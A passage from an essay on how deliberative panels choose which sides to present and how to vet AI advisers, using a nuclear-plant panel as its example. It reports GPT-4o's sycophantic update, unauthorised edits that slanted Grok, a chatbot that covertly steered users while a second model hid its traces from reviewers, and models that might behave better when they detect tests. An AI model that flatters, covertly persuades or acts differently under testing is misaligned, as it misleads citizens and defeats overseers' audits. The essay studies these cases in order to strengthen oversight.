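| Build none, close the two oldest, insulate homes | 2 |
| Close all four and replace them with wind power | 0 |
| Close all four and replace them with gas | 0 |

The middle position has moved from five reactors to two. Keeping the four old reactors was the most anti-nuclear position on the first list but is the second most pro-nuclear on the second. The case for building gets two hours instead of five. An organiser who wanted the plant could just as easily have listed ten, eight, six, four and zero reactors, which would have made the government's proposal the moderate choice.

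The middle position matters because an option gains support when it looks like a compromise between two others, as researchers who study consumer choice have found since the late 1980s. Equal time per position also rewards a camp for splitting. The two groups that would close every reactor get four hours between them only because they disagree about gas.

### Five ways to draw up the list

Teachers have a similar problem when they decide which questions to present as open. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to a 2007 paper by the philosopher Michael Hand, describes three possible criteria, all of which could apply to a citizens' panel.

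The simplest rule is to include whatever people in fact dispute. Organisers don't have to judge who is right, and anyone can check their list against newspapers and party platforms. Hand objects that this rule lets in too much, since some people dispute that the earth is round. The rule also rewards anyone who can manufacture a dispute, and it leaves out good options that nobody has proposed yet.

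Hand prefers what he calls the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. This would keep organisers from giving two hours to someone who denies that reactors produce radioactive waste. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, reports Hand's main argument that a teacher who stays neutral wherever people disagree implies that beliefs rest on consensus rather than evidence. Critics reply that pupils needn't draw this conclusion, just as they needn't conclude that a maths problem has no solution when a teacher sets it without giving one. Tillson accepts the reply and defends the criterion only where being misinformed has serious consequences, as with the link between smoking and cancer. He also thinks teachers should generally rely on expert consensus, since most of them can't assess the evidence themselves.

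But somebody has to judge what reason allows. Hand applied his criterion to whether homosexual acts are wrong. He examined three arguments that they are, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. People who agree with him may still hesitate to let a panel's organisers exclude positions in this way, because people who hold those positions are unlikely to accept the panel's verdict. Hand still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2026), after nearly two decades of objections.

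The public and experts can dispute very different things. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,414 Americans about six economic beliefs that run against the consensus among academic economists, including one that tax cuts pay for themselves and one about the benefits of rent control. Of the respondents, 93% held at least one of the six. A housing panel that never heard the case for rent control would seem rigged to many of its members, however firmly economists reject that case.

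The epistemic criterion works better for factual claims than for policies. There is a known answer to whether a reactor emits much carbon while running, but the decision to build one also depends on how people weigh cost, climate and risk. Reasonable people who agree on the facts can weigh these differently.

The political criterion treats a question as open if the basic values of the state, such as equal rights and liberties, neither commend nor condemn an answer. This gives officials a reason, independent of their own opinions, to exclude a position. If someone proposed putting the plant in an immigrant district because its residents can't vote, officials could refuse to hear the proposal. But philosophers disagree about what those basic values are, and nearly everything people say about nuclear power is compatible with them, including claims that are plainly false. Some liberal philosophers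 would combine the two criteria, applying the epistemic one only within limits that politically reasonable citizens accept. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this approach either leads to absurd results or undermines itself.

Organisers can also include whatever positions organised stakeholders demand. These groups know the subject and are the most able to obstruct the decision afterwards if ignored. But they can represent only interests that have organised. In South Korea, neither camp argued for what majorities eventually chose.

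Finally, the organisers could ask the panel members what they think and list those positions. This is the most democratic method, and it makes outside manipulation difficult. But the members know little when they arrive, so their list will mostly repeat what has been in the news. A small panel will also miss minority views. If 2% of the country holds a view, a random panel of 100 has about a 13% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a table of ten has about an 82% chance.

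No single criterion is good enough. Organisers would do better to collect positions from members, stakeholders and outsiders, exclude only those that violate basic rights, and apply the epistemic criterion to the factual claims each position rests on. Somebody still has to merge similar positions and decide where to stop, and those choices moved the middle position from five reactors to two.

### Q-methodology and the representation of discourses

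Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, propose a more systematic way to make the list, which is to have deliberating bodies represent discourses. A discourse is a shared way of making sense of an issue, including assumptions about who can act and from what motives. They identify at least four in criminal justice. People who attribute crime to the psychology of criminals favor retribution, those who attribute it to rational choice favor deterrence, those who attribute it to social conditions favor social policy, and those who attribute it to offenders' isolation from society favor restorative justice. A panel asked only whether sentences should be longer would hear two sides and might never consider social policy or restorative justice.

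Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest using Q-methodology to find the discourses. Researchers collect several hundred statements about the issue from discussion groups, letters to newspapers, talk radio and speeches. They choose 35 to 60 that cover different aspects of the issue, such as who is responsible and what motivates them. Each participant then sorts these statements from most agree to most disagree. Researchers use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of people who sorted the statements similarly, and they interpret each shared pattern as a discourse. They can also calculate how closely each person matches each pattern and pick the closest matches to represent it.

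A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses. The first expressed continued commitment to democracy despite its failures there, the second regret at the end of the Soviet Union, and the third a desire for economic development under a disciplined autocracy. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the best match for the first was a public relations manager, who scored 70. The best matches for the third were a student and a construction worker who said he didn't care about politics, who both scored 60. Someone looking for spokesmen among parties and lobby groups would have been unlikely to find the construction worker.

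For the nuclear panel, Q-methodology might identify people who like nuclear power but don't trust the company that would run the plant. A list with one side for and one against would leave out their position, although their concern might lead to a useful recommendation about who should own the plant.

The method identifies the range of viewpoints, not how many people hold each one, so according to Participedia a random sample offers no particular benefit. Dryzek and Niemeyer consider this an advantage. They want every relevant discourse represented, however few people hold it, because a policy improves when people criticise it from many directions. They also cite research in which groups that lean one way at the start move further that way as they talk. If 80% of the speakers favour the plant because 80% of the public does, the discussion may exaggerate that majority. Another study they cite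 found that a message's influence depended more on how often people heard it than on how many people presented it. That fits the charity experiment, in which AI facilitators made stray suggestions look serious by repeating them.

But researchers choose the statements, and a viewpoint that no statement expresses can't appear in the results. They also decide how many patterns to keep, which the statistics don't fully settle. Dryzek and Niemeyer concede that the method risks giving power to an unaccountable elite of social scientists, and they suggest using several methods as a check. They add that choosing the people who match one discourse most closely is a bit like selecting for extremism. They would consider a second chamber of people who sympathise with more than one discourse.

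If organisers asked a capable AI adviser to collect the statements and reduce them to 40, it could remove a viewpoint long before anyone wrote a briefing. Stakeholders should therefore check the statements as carefully as the briefing.

### Choosing positions in proportion

In 2023 the computer scientists Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed a different approach, generative social choice, which does take into account how many people hold each view. People write down their opinions freely, a language model drafts statements that many of them might endorse, and an algorithm selects a short list. The process is meant to guarantee that any sufficiently large group with a common view gets a statement it supports. If there are *n* people and room for *k* statements, a group is large enough when it has at least *n/k* members. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who agree should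 get a statement they support.

This rule makes it harder for a camp to gain by splitting, because 20 people who divide into two groups of ten are no longer entitled to two places. It also gives organisers a public reason for stopping at five. But it would leave out a position with five supporters, even if they had the best argument.

For a briefing, Dryzek and Niemeyer seem to have the better principle. The panel needs to hear a good argument against the plant whether 5 or 50 of its members already believe it. Proportional selection suits the end of the process better, when organisers summarise what the members concluded. In both cases the guarantee covers only opinions people already have. The language model that drafts the statements also determines which opinions are similar enough to share a statement.

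### When equal treatment misleads

If every discourse gets equal time regardless of its support, a position with hardly any evidence may get as much time as one with a great deal. This false balance can mislead people even when each speaker is clearly identified and nobody hides the state of expert opinion.

In an experiment published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They were worse at telling questions on which the economists nearly all agreed from questions that divided them, even though they had seen the same numbers as the other participants. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke reported a similar result for vaccines in 2013. People who read an article presenting both sides of the supposed link with autism were less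 certain that vaccines don't cause it, and more likely to think that experts disagreed, than people who read only the side that the evidence supports.

Telling people how strong the evidence is on each side may not be enough, because Koehler's participants knew how many experts held each view and the comments still misled them. Organisers could go further and give equal time only to disagreements about values. If nearly all specialists agree about how much carbon a reactor emits, the briefing would state the figure once, and the two camps would spend their time on what to do about it.

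These experiments used short texts that people read alone. Panel members have days to ask why 19 experts disagree with the twentieth, which may reduce the effect, or may increase it if the twentieth is the better speaker.

The remedy also requires someone to decide which disputes the evidence has settled, and South Korea's camps couldn't agree even on electricity prices. Wrongly declaring a dispute settled does about as much damage as wrongly declaring it open. A panel would be safer if the briefing named the experts who made that judgment and any camp could publish a short objection.

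### Ireland's Yes and No

Ireland has had to work out in court what equal treatment means in a constitutional referendum, where voters can choose only Yes or No. Before the 1995 referendum on legalising divorce, the national broadcaster RTÉ gave the two sides roughly equal time in its news and discussion programmes, which made up 98% of its coverage. In the other 2%, campaigners spoke unopposed. Campaign groups on each side got ten minutes of this time, and political parties got thirty. All the parties with broadcasts favoured Yes, so Yes had 40 minutes in total and No had 10.

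In *Coughlan v. Broadcasting Complaints Commission* (2000), the Supreme Court of Ireland upheld a ruling that this was constitutionally unfair. Judge Denham reasoned that a referendum always has two sides, because even if every party wants change, the existing constitution is the alternative. She added that fairness didn't require mathematical equality. Judge Barrington, by contrast, thought that agreement among all the parties could be an extremely important political fact, and that a broadcaster who arranged programmes to contradict them would itself be entering politics.

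Denham gave weight to the positions themselves, whereas Barrington considered who held them. Denham's approach protects a minority that has no party behind it. Under Barrington's, voters would have heard nearly the whole political class argue for one side and much less from the other.

Broadcasters took the judgment more literally than Denham had and began timing both sides with a stopwatch. After this became an issue in the 2008 referendum on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, a parliamentary committee concluded that it was unreal and impractical, according to *Broadcasting of Referendum Campaigns* (McGonagle, 2009). The committee wanted broadcasters to treat all sides fairly but to consider the relative strength and standing of parties, groups and speakers, as they do in general elections. This would have moved Ireland some way towards Barrington's position. In 2014 a minister told Ireland's parliament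 that the 50% rule came from an interpretation of the judgment, not from any law or regulator's guidance (Oireachtas, 2014). The Irish news site The Journal explained in its coverage of two referendums that balance was in practice more about quality than quantity.

Voters can also hold more than two positions when a ballot offers only two answers. In 2002 Irish voters narrowly rejected an amendment on abortion that some opponents thought too restrictive and some anti-abortion campaigners thought not restrictive enough. Giving the No side equal time didn't settle which of these two groups should get it.

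Ireland also tried having a public body write the case for each side. The All-Party Oireachtas Committee on the Constitution's *Sixth Progress Report* (2001) traces this to the divorce referendum, when the Supreme Court stopped the government from spending £500,000 of public money on a Yes campaign. A temporary commission of three senior officials gathered arguments from the public and the media and prepared a leaflet for every household. The *Referendum Act, 1998* made the commission statutory, chaired by a judge. It had to explain each proposal and set out the arguments for and against in a way that was "fair to all interests concerned". For the referendum on the EU's Amsterdam Treaty, it paid for advertisements in which actors presented both cases, according to IRIS Merlin, a media law database.

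This lasted only three years. In June 2001 Irish voters rejected the EU's Nice Treaty on a low turnout. A minister then told the Oireachtas (2001) that the all-party committee had recommended removing the commission's duty to present both sides' arguments and letting it distribute money equally between the two camps instead. The *Referendum Act, 2001* reduced the duty to explaining the proposal in general terms. One opponent of the bill warned the Oireachtas (2001) that campaigns would then depend more on the parties' own money, and suspected that the change was meant to help the Yes side in a second vote on Nice. A critic in the Irish magazine Village goes further, claiming that the commission's advertisements had for the first time put serious money behind the No arguments, that this was a major reason for the defeat, and that the government then rushed the change through parliament in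 a couple of hours on the last day before Christmas.

The timing looks bad, but choosing the arguments was also difficult. A judge and a few officials had to pick the best arguments against a complicated treaty, and any selection would have displeased someone. Limiting the commission to explanation meant it no longer had to choose, but it also left the arguments to whoever could pay to publicise them, much as in Oregon's pamphlet. The *Electoral Reform Act 2022* gave a new Electoral Commission the same narrower duty.

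Explanation isn't automatically neutral either. The Irish Times' *Court rules on information in children's poll* reports that judges in a dispute over a children's rights referendum found that the government's information booklet, website and advertisements had failed to be fair, equal, impartial and neutral. Someone who explains a nuclear plant without arguing for or against it still has to decide whether to mention the alternatives.

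### What AI companies count as the sides

AI companies now test whether their models treat political sides equally, and they too have to choose the sides first. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests from opposite political positions, such as one for an argument for the Democratic approach to healthcare and one for the Republican approach. Another AI model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

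This is a sensible way to find a model that writes an essay for one party and only a list for the other. But the test compares two answers, and a panel member usually sees only one of them. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments, and Sonnet 4.5's did so only 28% of the time. A model could therefore be even-handed across a hundred members while giving each of them a one-sided account.

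OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. It worded the questions in five ways, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for faults such as covering one perspective more fully than another, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias, though most answers in ordinary use had nothing to do with politics. The five wordings vary only from left to right, so they don't represent five positions as the table of reactors does.

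Both companies based their tests mainly on American politics, so the tests suit a nuclear panel poorly. In 2024 the US Senate voted 88 to 2 to pass a law to speed up reactor licensing. If a test took its sides from the two parties, there could be almost no disagreement to balance, and an adviser might pass without mentioning wind power or the people living next to the site.

The US government has also set a standard. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas that models must not favour. In December 2025 the government added a requirement that vendors measure political bias, according to a Reuters report that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite. The order doesn't list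 the sides between which a model should be neutral. But calling one contested set of ideas a dogma is a decision about sides, and a president with different politics could choose a different set.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality in AI is impossible, and proposed eight ways to approximate it. For example, a model can refuse to answer, avoid taking a position, present several reasonable views, or be open about its bias. Developers can also aim for neutrality in a system as a whole, or rely on a range of different systems. Presenting several reasonable views looks like the best choice for a panel, since an adviser that refuses to discuss the plant is no help. But this raises Hand's problem again, because the model judges which views are reasonable, separately in every conversation.

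Researchers have begun to measure how well models' answers represent different views. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans for their opinions on 60 questions and had them rate eight models' answers. They grouped people by their opinions and treated a group's view as covered if its members felt that the answer represented it. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that an answer covers every group's view. This test comes closest to what a panel needs, because the sides come from people rather than from a company or a party system. Like other lists made by participants, though, it doesn't count a good position as missing if nobody in the sample holds it. The team also built an automated version that returns some of the judgment to AI, because a model predicts how people would rate an answer.

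Hewitt and colleagues use past Deliberative Polls as their standard rather than listing sides themselves, but this leaves the choice of sides to the polls' organisers.

A panel's AI adviser can still make its own list of positions. When a member asks what the country could do instead of building the plant, the system might name three alternatives, and the member will probably take them to be the main ones. Organisers could publish a list of positions before anyone consults the system, and instruct it to mention all of them whenever a member asks about options. They could also have several people outside the project ask the system the same open question before the panel meets, to find out whether it keeps leaving out an option such as home insulation.

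Members will also decide for themselves which side the adviser is on. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against economic misconceptions, after warning some participants that it was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a five-point scale, and participants wrote longer, more argumentative replies. People in both parties became harder to persuade, although ChatGPT was giving the view of most economists. Such suspicion would be useful against a slanted adviser, but a camp that expects to lose could also weaken a fair one by calling it biased. Organisers would find that accusation easier to answer if they had published the list of sides and both camps had helped to write it.

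## Why does vetting a document not vet an interactive adviser?

Suppose both camps have agreed on a list of sides, and an advisory committee has approved a 70-page briefing that treats those sides fairly. The organisers then ask the committee to approve the AI adviser that will answer the panel's questions. The committee could read the whole briefing before participants did, but it can't read everything the adviser might write.

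### One text and many possible conversations

A briefing is a single text of known length that is the same for every reader and does not change once the committee approves it. An interactive adviser produces each reply during the conversation. The reply depends on what the member has typed so far, the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt), the model version, any documents or memories the system looks up, and usually chance. A committee that approves an adviser is therefore approving a range of possible conversations, almost none of which have taken place.

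Even if a member has only ten plausible questions to choose from at each turn and asks five in a row, there are 100,000 possible conversations, without counting different wordings of the same question. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than four years of full-time work to review them all.

Without a fixed document, panel members no longer all read the same text. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, shows that answers can differ between people. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 Americans let a browser extension put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of every answer. With memory on, answers moved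 towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale.

The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a user would have had trouble noticing it. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly differed. Two members of the nuclear panel, one who has often asked about climate change and one who has often asked about accidents, might get answers that lean in opposite directions, then argue as if they had read the same thing. Organisers can avoid most of this by giving everyone a fresh account without memory. Some variation would remain, because ChatGPT's wording changes each time it answers the same question.

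The panel also loses the chance to correct the text in advance. The Korean Nuclear Society could list 19 objections to its opponents' chapter because the chapter existed before participants read it, and Californians can ask a court to change a false sentence in a voters' pamphlet before it is printed. An interactive adviser writes its answers during the deliberation, so nobody can object to them in advance. A member reads each answer seconds later and may repeat it to the whole table before anyone else sees it.

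Finally, a document is a public record, so two critics who disagree about page 43 can both check it. If a member remembers the adviser dismissing the waste problem, and nobody has kept the conversation, asking again may produce a different answer. Neither those who suspect the adviser of bias nor the organisers who want to defend it then have a transcript to show the public.

### Changes after approval

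The adviser can also change after the committee has approved it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day.

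A panel that used ChatGPT that weekend would have consulted a different adviser, under the same name, from the one its committee had tested a week earlier. The committee would probably not have known, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. Panel members might well have liked the new version, as users had in a trial before its release. OpenAI gave that trial more weight than the doubts of some expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

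OpenAI changed the model itself, but editing the system prompt is quicker and cheaper, and one person can do it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI traced this to an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, IT-Online reported. Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its prompts.

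People noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place, but a change that summer was harder to see. In early July xAI told Grok to assume that some media information was biased, Fortune (2025) reported, and users complained that its answers had moved to the right. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the edits had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. When asked which political side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but named the left under the July prompt.

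This comparison was possible because the old prompts were available. Outsiders had nothing to compare for the US government's chatbot on America.gov. When the site opened on 29 September 2026, the chatbot at first contradicted President Trump by confirming that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. The next morning it refused to discuss the subject with some users, calling it political commentary, but still answered others. Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that it was answering again by the afternoon. It kept debunking some of Trump's other claims even while it was refusing such questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

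Officials may have changed the instructions, but experts who spoke to Lotz also offered innocent explanations. The site runs on two companies' models, which may treat the same question differently, and it can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. A model may also, by chance, answer a borderline political question one time and refuse it the next. Without the instructions and logs, no outsider could tell which explanation was right. A citizens' panel would be in the same position if its adviser stopped, halfway through a weekend, answering questions about reactor safety.

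### What testing can establish

Organisers can't read every possible conversation, but they can read a sample. Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations with the adviser and find no faults. If the true fault rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000). The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* faultless tests is 3/*n*. But 10,000 real conversations could still contain about ten faulty ones.

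A fault rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for one panel. If each of the 100 members has five conversations, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 500 is faulty, but one bad conversation will rarely decide a vote. A chatbot that serves a whole electorate needs a far lower fault rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 faultless tests, and someone competent would have to judge each one.

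The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the adviser goes wrong only when people ask about compensation for villagers, and 1% of the test conversations touch on that. Only 30 of the 3,000 conversations are then relevant, and the testers can say only that the adviser goes wrong in fewer than about one in ten conversations about compensation. Members who live near the site might ask mostly about that topic.

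Testers also often use a different product from the public, because they usually send questions to a model through a programming interface, which leaves out the instructions, tools and memory that ordinary users get. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the political edits, and it answered the same 41 questions much more neutrally than the public version. Organisers should test the exact system that members will use, through the same screen. Even then, a model that could detect tests might behave better during them, and repeating the same kind of test would not reveal this.

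A sample also shows how common a fault could be only if reviewers check for that fault. OpenAI's tests before the April update generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Slight slants are easy to miss when reviewers pass or fail conversations one at a time, because each answer may be acceptable by itself. Organisers would need to compare roughly 1,600 answers from each of two versions of an adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the size that CITP found.

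### Does conversation persuade more than text?

This would matter less if conversations influenced people less than printed pages do. Leading models can be more persuasive in conversation than human experts in persuasion, but studies disagree about whether the back-and-forth itself adds to the effect.

The clearest evidence that an AI model persuades more through conversation than through a static message comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by an AI model, and others talked with the same model. The conversation moved opinions 2.9 points further than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more).

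Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers expressing political views in class. Participants read a generic message, read a message tailored to them, or had a six-turn conversation. All the approaches moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of two points.

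Two other trials had similar results. In Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, participants received the same fact-checked arguments about immigration from a chatbot, from a human persuader or as plain text. Opinions moved towards the middle by similar amounts in all three groups, and if anything the plain text worked best. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) tested AI on 915 adults who had never been screened for bowel cancer. A single AI-written message and a chatbot both raised their intention to take a stool test by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, though the chatbot took three minutes longer.

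Conversation may persuade more mainly when it delivers more information. The message in the *Levers* experiments was short, while the conversations had room for many more claims. Walter's readers and chatbot users drew on the same list of arguments, so conversation had less to add. But one of the conversations in Argyle and colleagues' experiments doesn't fit this explanation. The model supplied no arguments and only asked people about their own reasons for changing their minds, yet this conversation was about as persuasive as the others.

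Organisers can decide how to supervise an adviser without knowing whether conversation is more persuasive than text, because the committee has checked only the text either way. The question matters more when they are deciding whether to replace the adviser with a longer booklet. On the evidence from Argyle and Walter, members might lose little by reading a good text instead, except answers to unexpected questions.

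### Restricting the adviser to approved material

Organizers can vet the material an adviser draws on instead of vetting the adviser itself. The chatbots in Kirklees and in the German citizens' assembly both relied on selected material, which a committee could read in full.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) explains why this helps only partly. A language model has learned from far more text than any library contains, and what it has learned can override the documents it is given. If organisers could restrict it completely to what the documents explicitly state, it would stop being useful, because good answers often require inferences. A member who asks how the plant would affect her electricity bill needs someone to combine the construction cost, the interest rate and her household's consumption. The approved documents may not contain that calculation.

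Vetting a library also doesn't determine which parts of it each person hears. In Walter's first experiment, on American aid to Ukraine, the chatbot had a list of fact-checked arguments, some to move supporters of aid towards the middle and others to move opponents there. It also had information about each participant's opinion, and hidden instructions to persuade them to choose the middle option. Compared with a control chatbot, it reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and part of the effect remained a month later. A committee could have approved every argument on the list without learning about those instructions.

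The control chatbot was also given a goal, which was to make people feel validated and more confident in the opinion they already held. Participants enjoyed talking to it and trusted it more than the chatbot that argued with them. Members' trust would therefore be a poor way to choose between advisers, just as users' approval misled OpenAI.

Organisers can be stricter and only let the system display approved passages, word for word. This rules out invented facts. But with 200 passages, there are nearly eight million ways to show three of them in order, so the committee still can't check every selection. For the most disputed topics, it could approve complete answers to the 200 likeliest questions and have the system only match each member's question to an answer. Vetting would then work almost as well as it does for a booklet, apart from bad matches. Members with an unexpected question would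 have to ask a human expert. That seems acceptable for questions about waste or cost, where a slanted answer could do the most damage, but it would be tedious for everything else.

### Freezing it

Organisers can also freeze the adviser's model version, system prompt, library and settings until the vote. This would have protected a panel from the April update and the edits to Grok. It also makes testing worthwhile, because the results then apply to the system that members will use.

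To freeze a system, organisers need control over it. If they rent access to a company's model, they depend on the company to keep the old version running unchanged. Running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers takes more skill, but it lets both camps keep a copy and confirm afterwards that nobody altered it.

However, freezing an adviser also prevents the organisers from fixing its faults. OpenAI was able to repair its model within days because the model was not frozen. The organisers need a rule for emergencies, for instance that they may switch the adviser off at once but may change it only with the consent of both camps, after repeating the tests and telling the members what changed. Freezing also preserves any slant in the instructions the committee approved, so it will still be there on the day of the vote.

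### Publishing the conversations

If organisers keep and publish every conversation, they restore part of the public record. Critics can quote an answer, the organisers can correct it in front of the whole panel, and anyone can check a camp's accusations. Corrections come late, but the two weeks between weekends leave time for them before the vote.

Members may not want their names next to questions that make them look ignorant or reveal an illness. In CITP's study, participants read each answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software then removed sensitive details they had missed. A panel could do the same and keep the unedited versions under seal in case of a dispute. Some members would still ask fewer questions if they knew others might read them.

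People who read the transcripts can also miss slanted advice. In a field experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot covertly argued about universal basic income. It raised the subject at most once in a relevant conversation, and only in passing. A second AI model looked for remarks that seemed forced, and when it found one in a closing paragraph, the system deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. Anyone who read 100 of these conversations at random would have found basic income mentioned in only three or four.

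The chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so the pooled transcripts contained both sides, and someone who counted the arguments in them might have concluded that it was fair. Detecting the steering requires comparing what the chatbot told each person with what that person already believed. On the nuclear panel, organisers would have to link each transcript to the member's answers in the first survey. They could use code numbers instead of names and give both camps access to the linked records.

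If auditors could easily miss a pattern that the chatbot's designers put into 92,308 sessions, they shouldn't expect to find an unknown one by browsing.

### Warning the members

Organisers could also tell members to be on their guard. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a model that would argue against their opinion, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

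The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. It worked about equally well on housing policy and 15 other political topics. That is a large effect for so short a text, and the warning is easy to print at the top of the screen. But about half the change in opinion remained. If the same proportion held for the 14-point shift in the British experiments, a warned member would still move by about seven points, nearly as far as an elite human debater moved people without any warning.

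Orchinik and Rand didn't test how a warning changes people's response to accurate, balanced advice. In both experiments every model was trying to persuade, so participants were always right to become warier. A panel hopes for a fair adviser, and if a warning also leads members to discount a fair adviser by half, they will miss much of what it could have taught them.

There are some hints that this could happen. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the model would argue. They could have used this to correct for the slant more precisely, but they resisted no more than those who had read only the general warning. They may have discounted everything. However, the groups were small enough to hide a moderate difference. Participants' trust in AI in general also didn't clearly fall, which suggests a more targeted reaction.

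DiGiuseppe and Robison provide more direct evidence, from a model that was giving the view of most economists. Among participants who firmly held a misconception, 34% abandoned it after talking with ChatGPT normally, compared with 22% of those who had read the strongest warning that it was biased against their party. A notice that mentioned bias without giving its direction did significantly less harm. So organisers should prefer neutral wording like Orchinik and Rand's, and should be wary of letting one side write the warning. They could also test the wording beforehand on people outside the panel, giving half a deliberately slanted adviser and half a balanced one. A good warning would reduce the slanted adviser's influence much more than the balanced one's.

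### Checking where opinions end up

Since nobody can read every conversation, organisers might instead look at how opinions change. For example, in *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues compared the effects of AI conversations with those of past Deliberative Polls.

The 65 proposals covered taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy (including one to encourage a new generation of nuclear plants), and chatbot design. Participants talked for about ten minutes on average with models instructed to discuss the topic but not to persuade. Chance alone would produce such a match between their shifts and those in the polls about twice in 100 tries for the general political questions and once in 100 for the chatbot questions.

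The six models had very similar effects on opinions, even though participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This is another reason not to rely on members' ratings when choosing an adviser.

The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the conversations left it practically unchanged (+0.03). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, but not clearly more than in the control group, which had discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since a model may agree with people more readily than a stranger from the other party would, but they haven't tested this.

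Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models until their influence matches that of the polls. A model could reach the right average without giving anyone a good reason. It might also do better than the poll, for example by supplying a fact that the briefing left out, and training would then penalise it for the improvement. The polls also go out of date.

Walter's chatbot shows how easily a model could meet such a target. It narrowed the gap between the two sides on Ukraine because it was instructed to move everyone to the middle. Its results would have looked more like a Deliberative Poll's than those of any of the six models did. But its users hadn't questioned any experts or met anyone who disagreed with them. If developers train a model to narrow the gap, a narrower gap is no longer evidence of deliberation.

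The benchmark is also of little direct use to the nuclear panel, because a government convenes a panel on questions that no earlier poll has answered. But organisers could adapt the idea by using their own vetted briefing as the standard. Before the panel met, they would recruit people from outside it, have them all read the briefing, and then have half of them question the adviser. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, 250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the groups. A difference wouldn't prove that the adviser was slanted, since the adviser might have filled a real gap in the briefing, but the committee could use it to decide which conversations to read first.

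## Does competition between two advisers help lay judges find the truth?

A second AI adviser can read every answer the first one gives, which a committee can't, and can object before a panel member repeats an answer to the others. Whether this helps depends on how well people who can't check the facts themselves judge between two opposed experts. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly with courts in mind, and AI researchers have studied it since 2018. On factual questions, a second adviser seems to protect people fairly well from a bad first one, but people would do even better with a single adviser who was reliably honest.

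### Why opponents might reveal everything

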